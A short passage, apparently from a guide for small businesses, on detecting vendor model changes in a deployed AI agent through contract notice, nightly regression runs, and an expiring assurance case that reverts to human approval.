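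The shop can retest only if it knows that something has changed. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can replace the model without telling the shop, so the contract should require notice and let the shop keep using the old version while it retests. As a backup, the shop can run the same 100 requests every night and compare the agent's decisions with the previous night's. A sudden rise in differences would suggest an unannounced change.

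Customers and products can also change too gradually to trigger any of these tests, so the owner should give the assurance case an expiry date, perhaps six months after the last full test. If nobody has renewed the case by then, the owner should again require human approval for the agent's decisions.
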